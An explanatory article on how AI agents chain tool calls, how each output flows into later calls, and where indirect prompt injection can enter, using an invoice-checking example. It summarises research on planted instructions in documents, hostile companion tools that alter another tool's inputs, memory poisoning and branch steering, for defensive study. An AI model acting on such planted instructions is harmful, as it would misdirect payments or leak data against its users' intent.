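# Multi-step tool chains in AI agents: how each call's output feeds the next and where influence can enter

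## What a tool chain is and how an agent runs one

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text piece by piece, works through a task by requesting actions and reading their results. It acts through tools, which are functions that fetch a file, search the web, query a database or send an email. Some tasks need only one tool, but others need several in sequence because the agent needs information from one before it can use the next. A sequence in which later calls depend on earlier outputs is called a tool chain.

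Suppose a company gives an agent access to its invoices and its ledger. A user asks whether the latest invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper, matches the ledger. The agent retrieves the invoice, which lists the supplier number S-1042 and the amount 1,860. It then queries the ledger for that supplier, gets 1,680 and reports a difference of 180. The supplier number came from the invoice, not the user, and a different number there would have produced a different ledger query. A dependency is a link like this one, where one call's output affects a later call. Dependencies make chains useful, but they can also carry a misprint or a planted instruction from one document into a database or an email several steps later.

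### Tools, schemas and the harness

An LLM produces text. It cannot open a file or query a ledger, so a developer has to write a function that does the work and describe that function to the model. The description is a schema: a structured text that gives the tool's name, its purpose and its arguments, meaning the values the tool needs in order to run. A schema for the ledger tool might look like this:

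```json
{
  "name": "query_ledger",
  "description": "Returns the latest ledger entry for one supplier.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Supplier number"}
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id"]
  }
}
```

A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with stated arguments, here `query_ledger` with `supplier_id` set to S-1042. The tool output, which many research papers call an "observation", is whatever the tool returns. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the output should typically be a string in any format the developer likes, and the model interprets it as needed. Developers can constrain the arguments more tightly with OpenAI's strict mode, which makes every call fit the function's schema. A required supplier number is then always present and always a string, but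 strict mode doesn't check whether the number belongs to Harlow Paper.

The harness is the ordinary software between the model and the tools. It runs the model, executes its tool calls and returns the outputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract between the application and the model: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's schema and result, but not the code that produces the result. Most tools run on the developer's side. Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its own servers, and may run several searches there before the developer's application receives anything back.

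The last part is the context, which is all the text the model receives when it generates its next step. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the tool schemas, the user's request, and the calls and outputs so far. OpenAI places the schemas in the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, so they take up room too.

### The loop

An agent runs a chain by repeating one short cycle.

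1. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
3. The harness reads the function name and arguments from each call and runs the function.
4. The harness appends the calls and their outputs to the context.
5. The harness sends the longer context back, and the model generates again.

The cycle normally ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call. It can end early, for instance when the response reaches a length limit or the model refuses, and developers often set a maximum number of rounds.

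*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps the conversation as a list of items. A tool call is one item, with a function name, arguments and an identifier. Its output is another item with the same identifier, so the model can match each result to its request. Codex adds new items at the end without changing the earlier ones, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. It does this so that the provider can reuse its computation for that prefix, whereas a change near the start would force the provider to begin again.

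With this design, a tool output that enters the context at the first step is still there, word for word, at the tenth. It stays until the context grows too long for the model, which can happen because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the list with a shorter one that represents what came before.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents against attack, put the loop into notation. The context at step $t$ is

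$$H_t = (T_u,\; A_{1:t-1},\; O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ is what the model did in steps 1 to $t-1$, and $O_{1:t-1}$ is the outputs it got back. Each action $A_t$ contains a set of tool calls $C_t$ and sometimes a passage of written reasoning; for following a chain, it is enough to read the formula as *user task, earlier calls, earlier outputs*. The formula leaves out the developer's instructions and the schemas, which usually stay the same from step to step. The next action is then

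$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $\pi$, the policy, stands for the LLM. The formula describes a draw from a probability distribution that depends on $H_t$, so the same context can lead to different calls on different runs. If $C_t$ is empty, the agent stops. Otherwise the harness runs the calls and adds $A_t$ and $O_t$ to the history to make $H_{t+1}$.

For the invoice task, the loop takes three steps.

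| Step | Context the model reads | What the model generates | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $H_1$: the user's question | `get_invoice(supplier="Harlow Paper", which="latest")` | The text of the invoice, including supplier number S-1042 and total 1,860 |
| 2 | $H_2$: the question, call 1, output 1 | `query_ledger(supplier_id="S-1042")` | The latest ledger entry for S-1042, amount 1,680 |
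| 3 | $H_3$: the question, calls 1 and 2, outputs 1 and 2 | The answer: the invoice and the ledger do not match, and differ by 180 | Nothing; the loop has ended |

At step 2, the model extracts the values itself, without a tool. It has the whole invoice in its context and copies the supplier number, S-1042, into the argument of its next call, the ledger query. It does not pass the amount, 1,860, to any call, and uses it only at step 3, to compare with the ledger's figure. Another developer might use a separate extraction tool, which would add a call and an output to the chain.

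That last comparison draws on both outputs. In general, every output is an input to the final response, including those the task turned out not to need. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the response as $R = M(T_u, (C_1, O_1), \ldots, (C_n, O_n))$, where $M$ is the model, $C_i$ is a call and $O_i$ is its output. Both formulas describe the case where every result passes through the context. Some systems also use other routes. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, for example, describes models that write a small program to run the tools and hold intermediate results outside the context.

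### Chains, scripts and parallel calls

A programmer could do the Harlow Paper check without an agent, by writing a script that fetches the invoice, asks an LLM for the supplier number and the total, queries the ledger and subtracts. A wrong supplier number would spoil the ledger query just as it would in an agent, but the programmer sets the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls scripted systems like this workflows, because they run LLMs and tools "through predefined code paths", and uses the word agent only for systems in which the LLM directs its own process and tool use. A simple script of this kind queries the ledger next whatever the invoice contains. In an agent, the model chooses the next call after reading the invoice, so the invoice's text can influence that choice.

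Agents are useful because of that freedom. If the invoice were a credit note, or had no supplier number, a model could search the supplier list, while the script would fail unless someone had already written a branch for that case. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns in the same guide of higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors". For tasks that divide cleanly into fixed parts, it suggests a workflow, where the programmer can put a check between steps.

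Many systems fall between the two. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, and to merge functions that always run one after the other. If the user had opened Harlow Paper's account page before asking the question, the harness could insert S-1042 itself. The model would still decide whether to query the ledger, but the invoice would no longer determine which supplier's entry came back.

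A model can also make parallel calls by putting several calls into one response. It writes all of them from the same $H_t$, before any has run, so none can use another's output. If the agent knew the supplier number from the start, it could request the invoice and the ledger entry together and combine the results only in its answer. In the original task, it must get the invoice first because only the invoice supplies the number that the ledger query needs.

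### One stream of text

The agent should act on the user's question and treat the text of the invoice only as material to examine. But both arrive in the same context, so the model has to work out from the text which is which.

Harnesses do mark the parts of the input. In Codex's opening prompt, each item has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The order, from most weight to least, is system, developer, user and assistant. But the marks are also part of the input, and they do not always match who wrote the text. In Anthropic's interface, the harness returns tool outputs in a message with the user role, in blocks labeled as tool results. The text of Harlow Paper's invoice therefore reaches the model in the same kind of message as the user's request, with a label to distinguish them.

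David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with SQL injection, an older database problem. Attackers typed fragments of SQL, the language of database commands, into web forms, and poorly written websites ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. LLMs have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right place, which David C counts among the active lines of research. But he regards all such methods as additions to a technology that lacks this distinction, and thinks it quite possible that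 nobody will ever completely solve the problem.

Prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker gets text into the context that the model follows as an instruction, against the intentions of the developer or the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction into the user's input, for example by typing it into a chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking for approval, knowing that a recruiter's software will pass the CV to an LLM. In the invoice task, the attacker could be anyone who can put words on the invoice.

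Tool chains are mainly exposed to indirect injection. He and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model, and who can act only through what the tools return. In their notation, an altered output $O'_t$ produces an altered context $H'_{t+1}$, and the same policy $\pi$ then generates the next action from it. The agent's software still works as designed. An accidental misprint on the invoice would enter the context in the same way, but it would not be an injection because it contains no instruction.

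### From ReAct to the Model Context Protocol

The loop in its present form dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a Google LLM to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations, with a simple Wikipedia tool for looking things up. In a sample of failed runs on a question-answering test, it attributed 23% of the failures to searches that had returned nothing useful, an early sign of how much a later step depends on an earlier output. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. It showed that planted text could control whether and how an application called other services. Commercial function calling came four months later, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced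 two models trained to recognise when a function was needed and to write its arguments. The same post warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct a model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to use trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real-world effects. Developers still had to build a separate connection for each data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered an open standard to replace these connections. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls over the protocol in August as in January.

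## How one call's output reaches the next call

In the invoice task, the model reads the supplier number S-1042 on the invoice and writes it as an argument to the ledger query. A value can also pass between calls inside a program the model has written, be stored in a file or database until a later call reads it, or go through another tool that changes its format. The route determines who can alter the value on the way and what someone checking the agent's work afterwards will find.

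### Through the context

A dependency graph of the task has a point for the user's question, for each tool output and for the answer, with an arrow wherever one of them affects another. For the Harlow Paper check, the arrows run:

- from the question to everything after it, since the model receives the question again at every step;
- from the invoice to the ledger entry, because the model copies S-1042 from the invoice into the query;
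- from the ledger entry to the answer, which uses the figure 1,680;
- from the invoice to the answer, which uses the figure 1,860.

The arrow from the invoice to the answer would be there even if the answer needed no figure from the invoice. Suppose the user had asked only what the ledger shows for Harlow Paper, and the agent had fetched the invoice just to find the supplier number. The answer would then need only one figure, 1,680. But the model writes the answer from the context $H_3$, which still contains the whole invoice. A line on the invoice about a late-payment fee could lead the model to mention the fee, even though that line was never in any call's arguments. The arguments therefore don't show everything an answer can depend on.

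Whoever writes the invoice chooses the supplier number, and the model can then miscopy it. A six-character number is easy to copy, but Anthropic warns in its November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data between calls. In the post's example, an agent attaches a meeting transcript to a sales record. The model receives the transcript as one tool's output and must write it all out again as another tool's argument, which could mean processing an extra 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

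This route leaves a fairly good record because the invoice and the ledger query both stay in the conversation, so a reviewer can search the invoice for S-1042 and find it. However, the identifiers that a harness like Codex attaches to calls only match each output to its own request, not to later calls that use it. A text search can't determine which earlier output supplied an argument if the number appears in two places or the model has converted it into another form.

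*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works related to recording what agents do, also points out that an output can influence a decision without supporting it. The invoice total supports the reported difference of 180. A line about a late fee might change how the model words its answer without supporting anything in it. A plain log of calls and outputs doesn't show which outputs supported the answer and which only influenced it.

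### Through code

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and values pass from one call to the next in the program's variables. If both of the company's tools returned labelled fields instead of free text, the model could write the invoice check like this:

```python
invoice = get_invoice(supplier="Harlow Paper", which="latest")
entry = query_ledger(supplier_id=invoice["supplier_id"])
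print(invoice["total"] - entry["amount"])
```

The program prints 180, and that is all the model gets back. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, a project that trained models to work this way, describe the difference in terms of what each step adds to the context. An ordinary call adds $A_t$ and the whole of $O_t$ to the history, as in the loop above. With a program $\rho_t$ that prints $r_t$, and with $\oplus$ for "followed by", the next context is instead

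$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus \rho_t \oplus r_t$$

and the outputs of the individual tools drop out of the formula. In the dependency graph, the arrows from the invoice and the ledger entry now lead to the printed figure, and only that figure leads to the answer. Variables can also outlast the program that created them. The *ProgAgent* software keeps them from one turn to the next, so a later program could use S-1042 although the number had never appeared in the context.

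Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the feature. OpenAI has the model write JavaScript and runs each program in a fresh, isolated environment, while Anthropic has it write Python. Both let the developer decide which tools a program may call.

Companies introduced programmatic calling mainly to save tokens. The largest figure in Anthropic's November post, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them, so it does not measure the saving from passing values in code. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from later that month, is a better guide. It reported that programmatic calling cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Anthropic's current documentation reports a similar saving of 38% in input tokens, with no change in accuracy, for a project-management test with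 75 tools. But on customer-service tasks with only one or two sequential calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. The Harlow Paper check, with its two short calls, looks more like the customer-service tasks.

It is less clear whether code makes chains more accurate. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct calls on 309 function-calling problems, and programs did as well or better for 11 of 14 models. On a separate set of 52 chained tasks, the paper reports that programs scored 18.8 percentage points higher on chains of twelve or more calls. Across all chain lengths, however, programs scored higher for six models, lower for seven and the same for one. The tools in these tests were stand-ins that returned their own arguments, so the model had to work out each intermediate value in its program from its own knowledge.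 The tests therefore measure how well a model can write a sequence of calls, but not how well code carries real outputs between them.

The *ProgAgent* experiments did use working tools. Li, He and colleagues doubled the data in each task's environment three times and measured the share of tasks that the model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts. The share fell from 95% to 42% with direct calls but stayed above 90% with programs. However, the comparison is biased towards programs, because the researchers kept only tasks that this model could sometimes solve with programs at every size. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of workplace agents, found a smaller difference. Programs used fewer tokens than direct calls and produced similar or slightly better results.

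With this method, the supplier still determines the number. The model never writes the number itself, so it can't miscopy it, but it can write a program that picks the wrong field. It also has to write the program before seeing the invoice. If the document turned out to be a credit note, the program above would still subtract the figures, and the model would receive a number with no sign that anything was unusual. Anthropic therefore recommends the method for data that should not influence the model's reasoning, and considers it less useful when the model should see every intermediate result. Some defences against injection use the same separation, hiding variables from the model that plans the calls.

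Even when an agent calls tools through code, text from a tool can reach the model without the program printing it. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, note that when a tool fails, agents commonly feed its error message back to the model word for word so that the model can revise the program. They also warn that tool outputs now arrive inside running code, which creates a new danger if the program executes an output as code.

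The program makes the dependency explicit, since its second line shows that the supplier number comes from the invoice. In Anthropic's version, the developer's application also handles every call, and each call carries a field that identifies the program run that made it. But the conversation contains only the program and the number 180, so a reviewer can find out which supplier the agent looked up only from the application's log, if the developer kept one.

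### Through storage

An agent can also save a value and read it back later. In an example from Anthropic's post, one program writes a thousand sales leads to a file, and a later program opens the file to continue the work. An agent can save working code in the same way and run it again on other tasks. If the company's agent saved the three-line program above with the wrong field name, every later invoice check would repeat the mistake.

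*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect dependencies between tools. In a direct dependency, a later tool takes a field from an earlier tool's output as its argument, possibly after the model has slightly reworked it. In an indirect dependency, one tool writes data to a shared place, such as a file, database record, search index or cache, and another tool reads it from there.

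ChainFuzzer looks for dangerous chains of both kinds. It starts with sinks, the tools at the end of a chain whose use can do harm. It searches each tool's code for operations such as running a command or querying a database, and counts the tool as a sink only if the tool's inputs can affect that operation. It then works backwards from each sink, adding a direct link where one tool returns a field that fits another tool's parameter, and an indirect link where one tool can write data that another can read. Many of these pairings make no practical sense, so an LLM discards chains that no agent would plausibly run for a real task.

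ChainFuzzer then tries to get an agent to run each remaining chain. It writes a request, compares the agent's calls with the intended ones, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. Finally, it tests whether hostile data that enters the chain can take effect at the sink.

Wu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. It found 199 sinks and 2,388 candidate chains, and got agents to run 2,213 of the chains reliably. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of the vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The researchers checked 200 of the chains by hand and found that 714 of the 740 links were real, and that 183 of the chains had only real links.

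These numbers are good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses most of what can go wrong, at least in these applications. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary use leads to trouble, because ChainFuzzer searched for dangerous endings and then composed requests to reach them. The hostile data came from the user in 225 of the 365 cases and from outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, in only 140. The researchers do not report how many of the vulnerabilities relied on indirect dependencies, so the study doesn't show whether storage is riskier than direct passing. The manual check also covers only the chains that ChainFuzzer found, so we don't know how many it missed.

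Storing a value lets more people and programs change it. If the agent keeps S-1042 in a supplier file and reads it back next month, anyone who can write to the file in the meantime can change the number. That could be a colleague correcting an entry, another agent, or an attacker who plants text in the agent's long-term memory. The first run's log records the agent writing the file and the second run's log records it reading the file, but neither records a change someone made by hand in between. To trace the value, a reviewer needs both logs and a history of the file.

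### Through another tool

Sometimes an output needs converting before the next tool can use it. If the ledger stored supplier numbers without the hyphen, a developer might add a tool that turns S-1042 into S1042, and the agent would call it between the invoice request and the ledger query. The people who wrote that tool, and anyone who controls a server it relies on, could then decide what number the ledger query receives.

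Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, studied how easily a hostile tool could get into that position. They assumed a developer had already installed the tool, believing it useful. In the two agent frameworks they examined, LangChain and LlamaIndex, tools cannot read each other's outputs directly and receive only what the model writes into their arguments. A tool that appears to help with another tool's inputs or results can still obtain both, because the model will call it and pass it the data.

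The researchers collected 281 tools from the two frameworks' public collections between October 2024 and March 2025, and could configure and run 66 of them without a paid account. Their scanner, Chord, automatically created a companion for each of these target tools and gave both tools to a test agent running GPT-4o. It then checked whether the agent called the companion just before or just after the target, in five runs for each position.

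| What the companion tool achieved | Target tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called it before or after the target | 50 |
| It collected data from the target's task | 48 |
| It altered the target's input or result | 45 |

The paper reports the first row as at least 75% of the tools. A tool counted as affected if the companion succeeded in at least one of five runs, which is a low bar, but many results were well above it. In both frameworks, for the typical affected tool, the agent called the companion before its target in all five runs. Placing the companion before the target worked for 47 tools, and placing it after worked for 35. In one run, the companion changed the company an agent was looking up from Netflix to Nike, and the stock-price tool then correctly returned Nike's price.

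GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the study does not show how current models would do. Li, Cui and colleagues did not expect better models to help much, because they had found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more susceptible, since they could infer how the two tools fitted together. The attack also required a hostile tool to be present. The 75% is the share of tools that such a tool could attach itself to, not the share that had been tampered with.

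The log of an agent with an inserted tool shows an extra call, with its input and output values. A reviewer could see that S-1042 had become a different number, but not the code or server that changed it. *Think Twice Before You Act*, a 2026 paper on hostile tool descriptions, points out that a tool's description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The description is in the context from the start, along with the other schemas, so even a complete list of calls would not include the tool responsible.

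### When a summary replaces the original

In long tasks, the text that a later call depends on may no longer be in the context. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI has since built this kind of compaction into the interface that developers use to run its models.

Suppose the harness compacts the conversation after the agent has fetched the invoice, and the model swaps two digits of the total when it writes the summary: "Harlow Paper, supplier S-1042, invoice total 1,680". The supplier number is right, so the agent queries the correct ledger entry, gets 1,680 and reports that the invoice matches. The model could have compared the ledger with the true total if the original invoice were still in the context, but after compaction it has nothing to check the summary against.

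In the dependency graph, the summary is a new node with an arrow from every earlier output, including the invoice, and an arrow to every later step. It works much like a tool that reformats a value, except that its input is the whole conversation so far. The summary might omit the late-payment fee, or keep it without mentioning the invoice it came from. The same could happen to an instruction that an attacker had put on the invoice.

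After compaction, the graph still describes the dependencies correctly but is much less informative. Before compaction, a reviewer could connect the ledger query to a particular line of the invoice. Afterwards, the context shows only that the query depends on the summary, which might depend on anything. The reviewer can check the connection only if the harness stores the original outputs separately.

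### When a sub-agent returns only a conclusion

Agents can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context. For example, the main agent might use a sub-agent to find Harlow Paper's latest invoice and compare it with the ledger. The sub-agent makes two tool calls and returns one sentence: "The invoice and the ledger differ by 180." This exchange appears in the main agent's context as a single tool call with a short output.

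As in programmatic tool calling, the invoice text never enters the main agent's context. The program above prints a figure that depends on two invoice fields, the total and the supplier number, and on the ledger's amount for that supplier. No other text on the invoice can affect that figure unless it causes an error. A sub-agent, however, writes its conclusion after reading the whole invoice, so any line can affect any word of the conclusion. If the invoice includes a note that the supplier has already corrected the total, the sub-agent might report that the total matches the ledger amount, and the main agent would see neither the note nor the figures.

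The full graph therefore has to include the sub-agent's own calls and outputs, with an arrow from its conclusion into the main agent's context. Someone who has only the main agent's log can see the sub-agent's task and conclusion, but not the steps between them. Wang and colleagues say that a record of a run should include delegation steps and messages between agents, but none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests whether a system can trace the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final output.

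## What an output can change, and when that is illegitimate

In the dependency graph of the Harlow Paper check, an arrow runs from the invoice to the ledger query. If a line on the invoice led the agent to email the ledger to a stranger, the same kind of arrow would run from the invoice to that email. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to know what the invoice changed and whether the invoice's author was entitled to decide that.

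### Data, control and branch influence

If an agent runs the same task twice with only one tool output changed, any later difference between the runs comes from that output, setting aside randomness in the model's choices. Each later call consists of a function and its arguments, and the output can affect either.

An output has data influence if it changes the value of a later call's argument or of the answer. If the invoice listed S-1024 instead of S-1042, the agent would still query the ledger, but it would get another supplier's entry. If the invoice total were different, the agent would make exactly the same calls but report a different discrepancy.

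An output has control influence if it changes which calls the agent makes, or their order. If the invoice had no supplier number, the agent might search the supplier list before querying the ledger. Control influence can be helpful, as with this extra search, or harmful, as with the email to a stranger.

Branch influence requires a plan fixed before the agent reads the output. Suppose the company's plan is to pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue and otherwise queue it for review. The due date on the invoice then determines which of the two permitted paths the agent takes, but nothing on the invoice can add a third. Harlow Paper could still avoid review by printing an earlier due date, and the agent would make only calls that the plan allows.

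Branch influence can closely resemble data influence. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The agent calls the same function either way, and only the recipient differs. Because the user named both recipients, the page's content can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but it can't legitimately introduce another recipient, such as Carol.

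### Other names for the same effects

Researchers have classified these effects for different purposes, and their terms don't match one to one. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's log for paths from sources to sinks. A source is a tool whose output may contain attacker-controlled text, such as a web search, and a sink, as before, is a tool whose use can do harm. The paper represents each step $s_i$ as a tool, its arguments and its result, and defines three classes of flow from a source $s_i$ to a later sink $s_j$.

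In explicit content propagation, a fragment of $result_i$ appears in $args_j$, either word for word or in a form that carries its meaning. A paraphrase of a web page in an outgoing report would count even if no phrase is copied exactly. Explicit content propagation is data influence restricted to flows that end in a sink.

In implicit control influence, $result_i$ affects the sink call although none of its content appears in $args_j$. Cai and colleagues define this by comparing the real run $\Pi$ with an imagined run $\Pi'$, in which neutral content replaces $result_i$. The influence exists if

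$$tool_j \notin \Pi' \quad \text{or} \quad args_j^{\Pi'} \neq args_j^{\Pi}$$

The formula means that the sink call either disappears from the imagined run or has different arguments there. In one of their examples, an email disguised as a policy update leads an agent to forward later messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages contain none of the email's text. The second half of the formula makes this class slightly wider than control influence. If a payment tool had an "urgent" setting, a sternly worded invoice might lead the model to switch it on. This would change only an argument, but that argument would contain no text from the invoice.

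The last class, asynchronous provenance reuse, covers cases where the source and the sink belong to different sessions or have a memory store between them. For example, an agent might save S-1042 in a supplier file and use it for a payment the next month. This class describes a route more than an effect, since the stored text may appear in the later call or may only influence the decision to make it. NeuroTaint therefore reports such a flow only if its check for one of the other two classes also succeeds.

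Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, classify attacks rather than flows. Their toolkit, MetaPI, turns ordinary tests of agents into tests of indirect prompt injection. An action-deflection attack redirects a change that the task already required, for example by altering the recipient of a payment. An action-injection attack adds a change the task did not include, such as sending a password to someone. Deflection is mostly data influence and injection is mostly control influence, but how an attack is classed depends on how broadly one describes the task. In one MetaPI test, a user asks an agent to delete all read email threads except those with a star or a priority label, and planted text misleads the agent about which threads are important, so it makes extra deletion calls. The researchers still class this as deflection, because deleting emails was the task.

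The sharpest disagreement is over branch influence. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate a computer through its screen. They call the malicious use of branch influence "branch steering" and class it as a data-flow attack. In their design, one model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen, and a second model reports what is on the screen. An attacker cannot change the calls in the plan, their order or the conditions between them, and can only change the value that a condition tests, for instance by making an advertisement look like the cookie notice that the plan expects to close. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, also treat branch steering as a failure of data-flow integrity, which they define as keeping outcomes within what the user authorised, even when those outcomes depend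 on untrusted data.

By contrast, *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes to branching as tool-selection manipulation, which adds, removes, replaces or reorders actions, rather than content-only manipulation, which changes only arguments or the response. The paper treats the agent as a black box, and from outside, an agent that takes a different branch performs different actions. Both classifications are consistent, but readers of a security claim need to know which one applies. A system with guaranteed control-flow integrity, in Foerster and colleagues' sense, could still let an invoice's due date determine whether anyone reviews the invoice.

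| Influence | Invoice case | Cai and colleagues | MetaPI | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The supplier number determines which entry the agent looks up | Explicit content propagation, if the value reaches a sink | Action-deflection, if an attacker alters a change the task required | Content-only manipulation |
| Control | A planted line leads the agent to email the ledger | Implicit control influence, if the email contains none of the invoice's text | Action-injection | Tool-selection manipulation |
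| Branch | The due date decides between payment and review | Implicit control influence, if the call contains none of the invoice's text | No separate term | Tool-selection manipulation |

### Would the agent have made the call anyway?

The formula for implicit control influence contains a counterfactual test that works for every kind of influence. The test is whether the agent would still make the same call if an output were replaced with neutral content. Cai and colleagues replace the output with a placeholder in the same format, such as a message that a search found nothing relevant. They then show an LLM both versions of the history and ask whether the agent would still make the call. The LLM's answer is an estimate and can be wrong.

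*CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence that removes one segment of the context at a time and measures how much each one supported the proposed call. It intervenes when an untrusted segment supported the call more than the user's request did. The defence from He and colleagues instead reruns the agent on versions of the outputs that keep the useful information but have less power to direct the agent.

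In the invoice task, replacing the invoice with a placeholder would leave the agent without a supplier number, so it would not query for S-1042. The invoice therefore influenced the query. However, the test can miss influence when it removes only one output at a time. If S-1042 also appeared in an email the agent had read earlier, the agent would still make the query after the removal of either the invoice or the email.

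A more serious limit is that the test doesn't distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. Removing the invoice would remove both the query for S-1042 and the email to a stranger. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool. The transfer depends on that output, but the user chose Alice as the recipient, and the tool's output carries no authority to change that choice.

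Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases of this kind to measure the effect. In each, they kept the authorised action, the needed value and the intended result the same, but moved the value from the user's request to the output of a legitimate tool. They scored the actions with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, using their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure because they had no released code for it. With both models, all 24 scores moved towards the attack end of the scale.

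They then changed the action itself, for instance by sending the money to Mallory, whom the user had never mentioned. These unauthorised actions scored as more like attacks overall, so the measure does detect a real difference. On average, though, the harmless change of source moved the score further than the change from an authorised to an unauthorised action. A threshold that let through every authorised action also let through most of the unauthorised ones.

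The 24 cases are artificial, and they do not show how often a working defence would make this mistake. But the same pattern appeared in 29 decisions from 25 ordinary benchmark tasks with no attacker. The user's request had the stronger influence in 75% of the relevant decisions when the user had supplied the needed value, and in 17% when the agent had to find it. People often use agents because they don't have the information themselves, so an agent that is doing its job will often depend heavily on its tools.

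### Who may decide what

If influence alone does not make an attack, the definition has to say something about permission. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that an instruction in outside data is necessary for an indirect prompt injection but not sufficient. Let $x$ be an input whose instructions led the agent to take action $a_t$, and let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the sources of that input. An injection has occurred if

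$$\exists s \in \mathcal{L}(x): \; s \notin S_{auth} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t) = 0$$

Here $S_{auth}$ is the set of authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user, and $H_a$ is 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. The full version of $H_a$ also depends on the task and the earlier steps. Nobody can compute these functions perfectly, and Siu and colleagues present them as what a defence has to approximate. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the oven temperature on the page is an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but it serves the task. If the user asks for a summary of emails, an instruction in a customer's email to send out all customer data does not serve the task.

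Another of their examples doesn't fit the formula. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user may choose the payment method. But they also accept that the purchase serves the task, so $H_a$ equals 1 and, under their formula, no injection has occurred. The usefulness of the whole action is too coarse a measure because it doesn't capture whether the recipe page's owner had any right to choose the payment method.

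MetaPI's threat model centers on that question. Suppose the user now asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper's latest invoice. The agent searches an inbox and finds the invoice, along with an unrelated newsletter. The analysis has four steps.

1. Find the necessary writes, which are the actions that change something outside the agent and that the task requires. Here the payment is one.
2. Find the necessary reads, which supply information for those writes. The inbox search is necessary because it supplies the amount. Any other read is accidental, even if the agent had a reason to try it.
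3. Divide each output into segments with one owner each. The invoice belongs to Harlow Paper and the newsletter to its publisher.
4. Separate participants, whose segments the task relies on, from bystanders, whose segments the agent merely came across. Harlow Paper is a participant and the publisher is a bystander.

A bystander has no legitimate say in the task, so any malicious outcome from a bystander's text counts as an attack. A participant's text counts as an attack only if the outcome "exceeds what the owner is entitled to claim or decide". Wang and colleagues call this the owner-authority rule.

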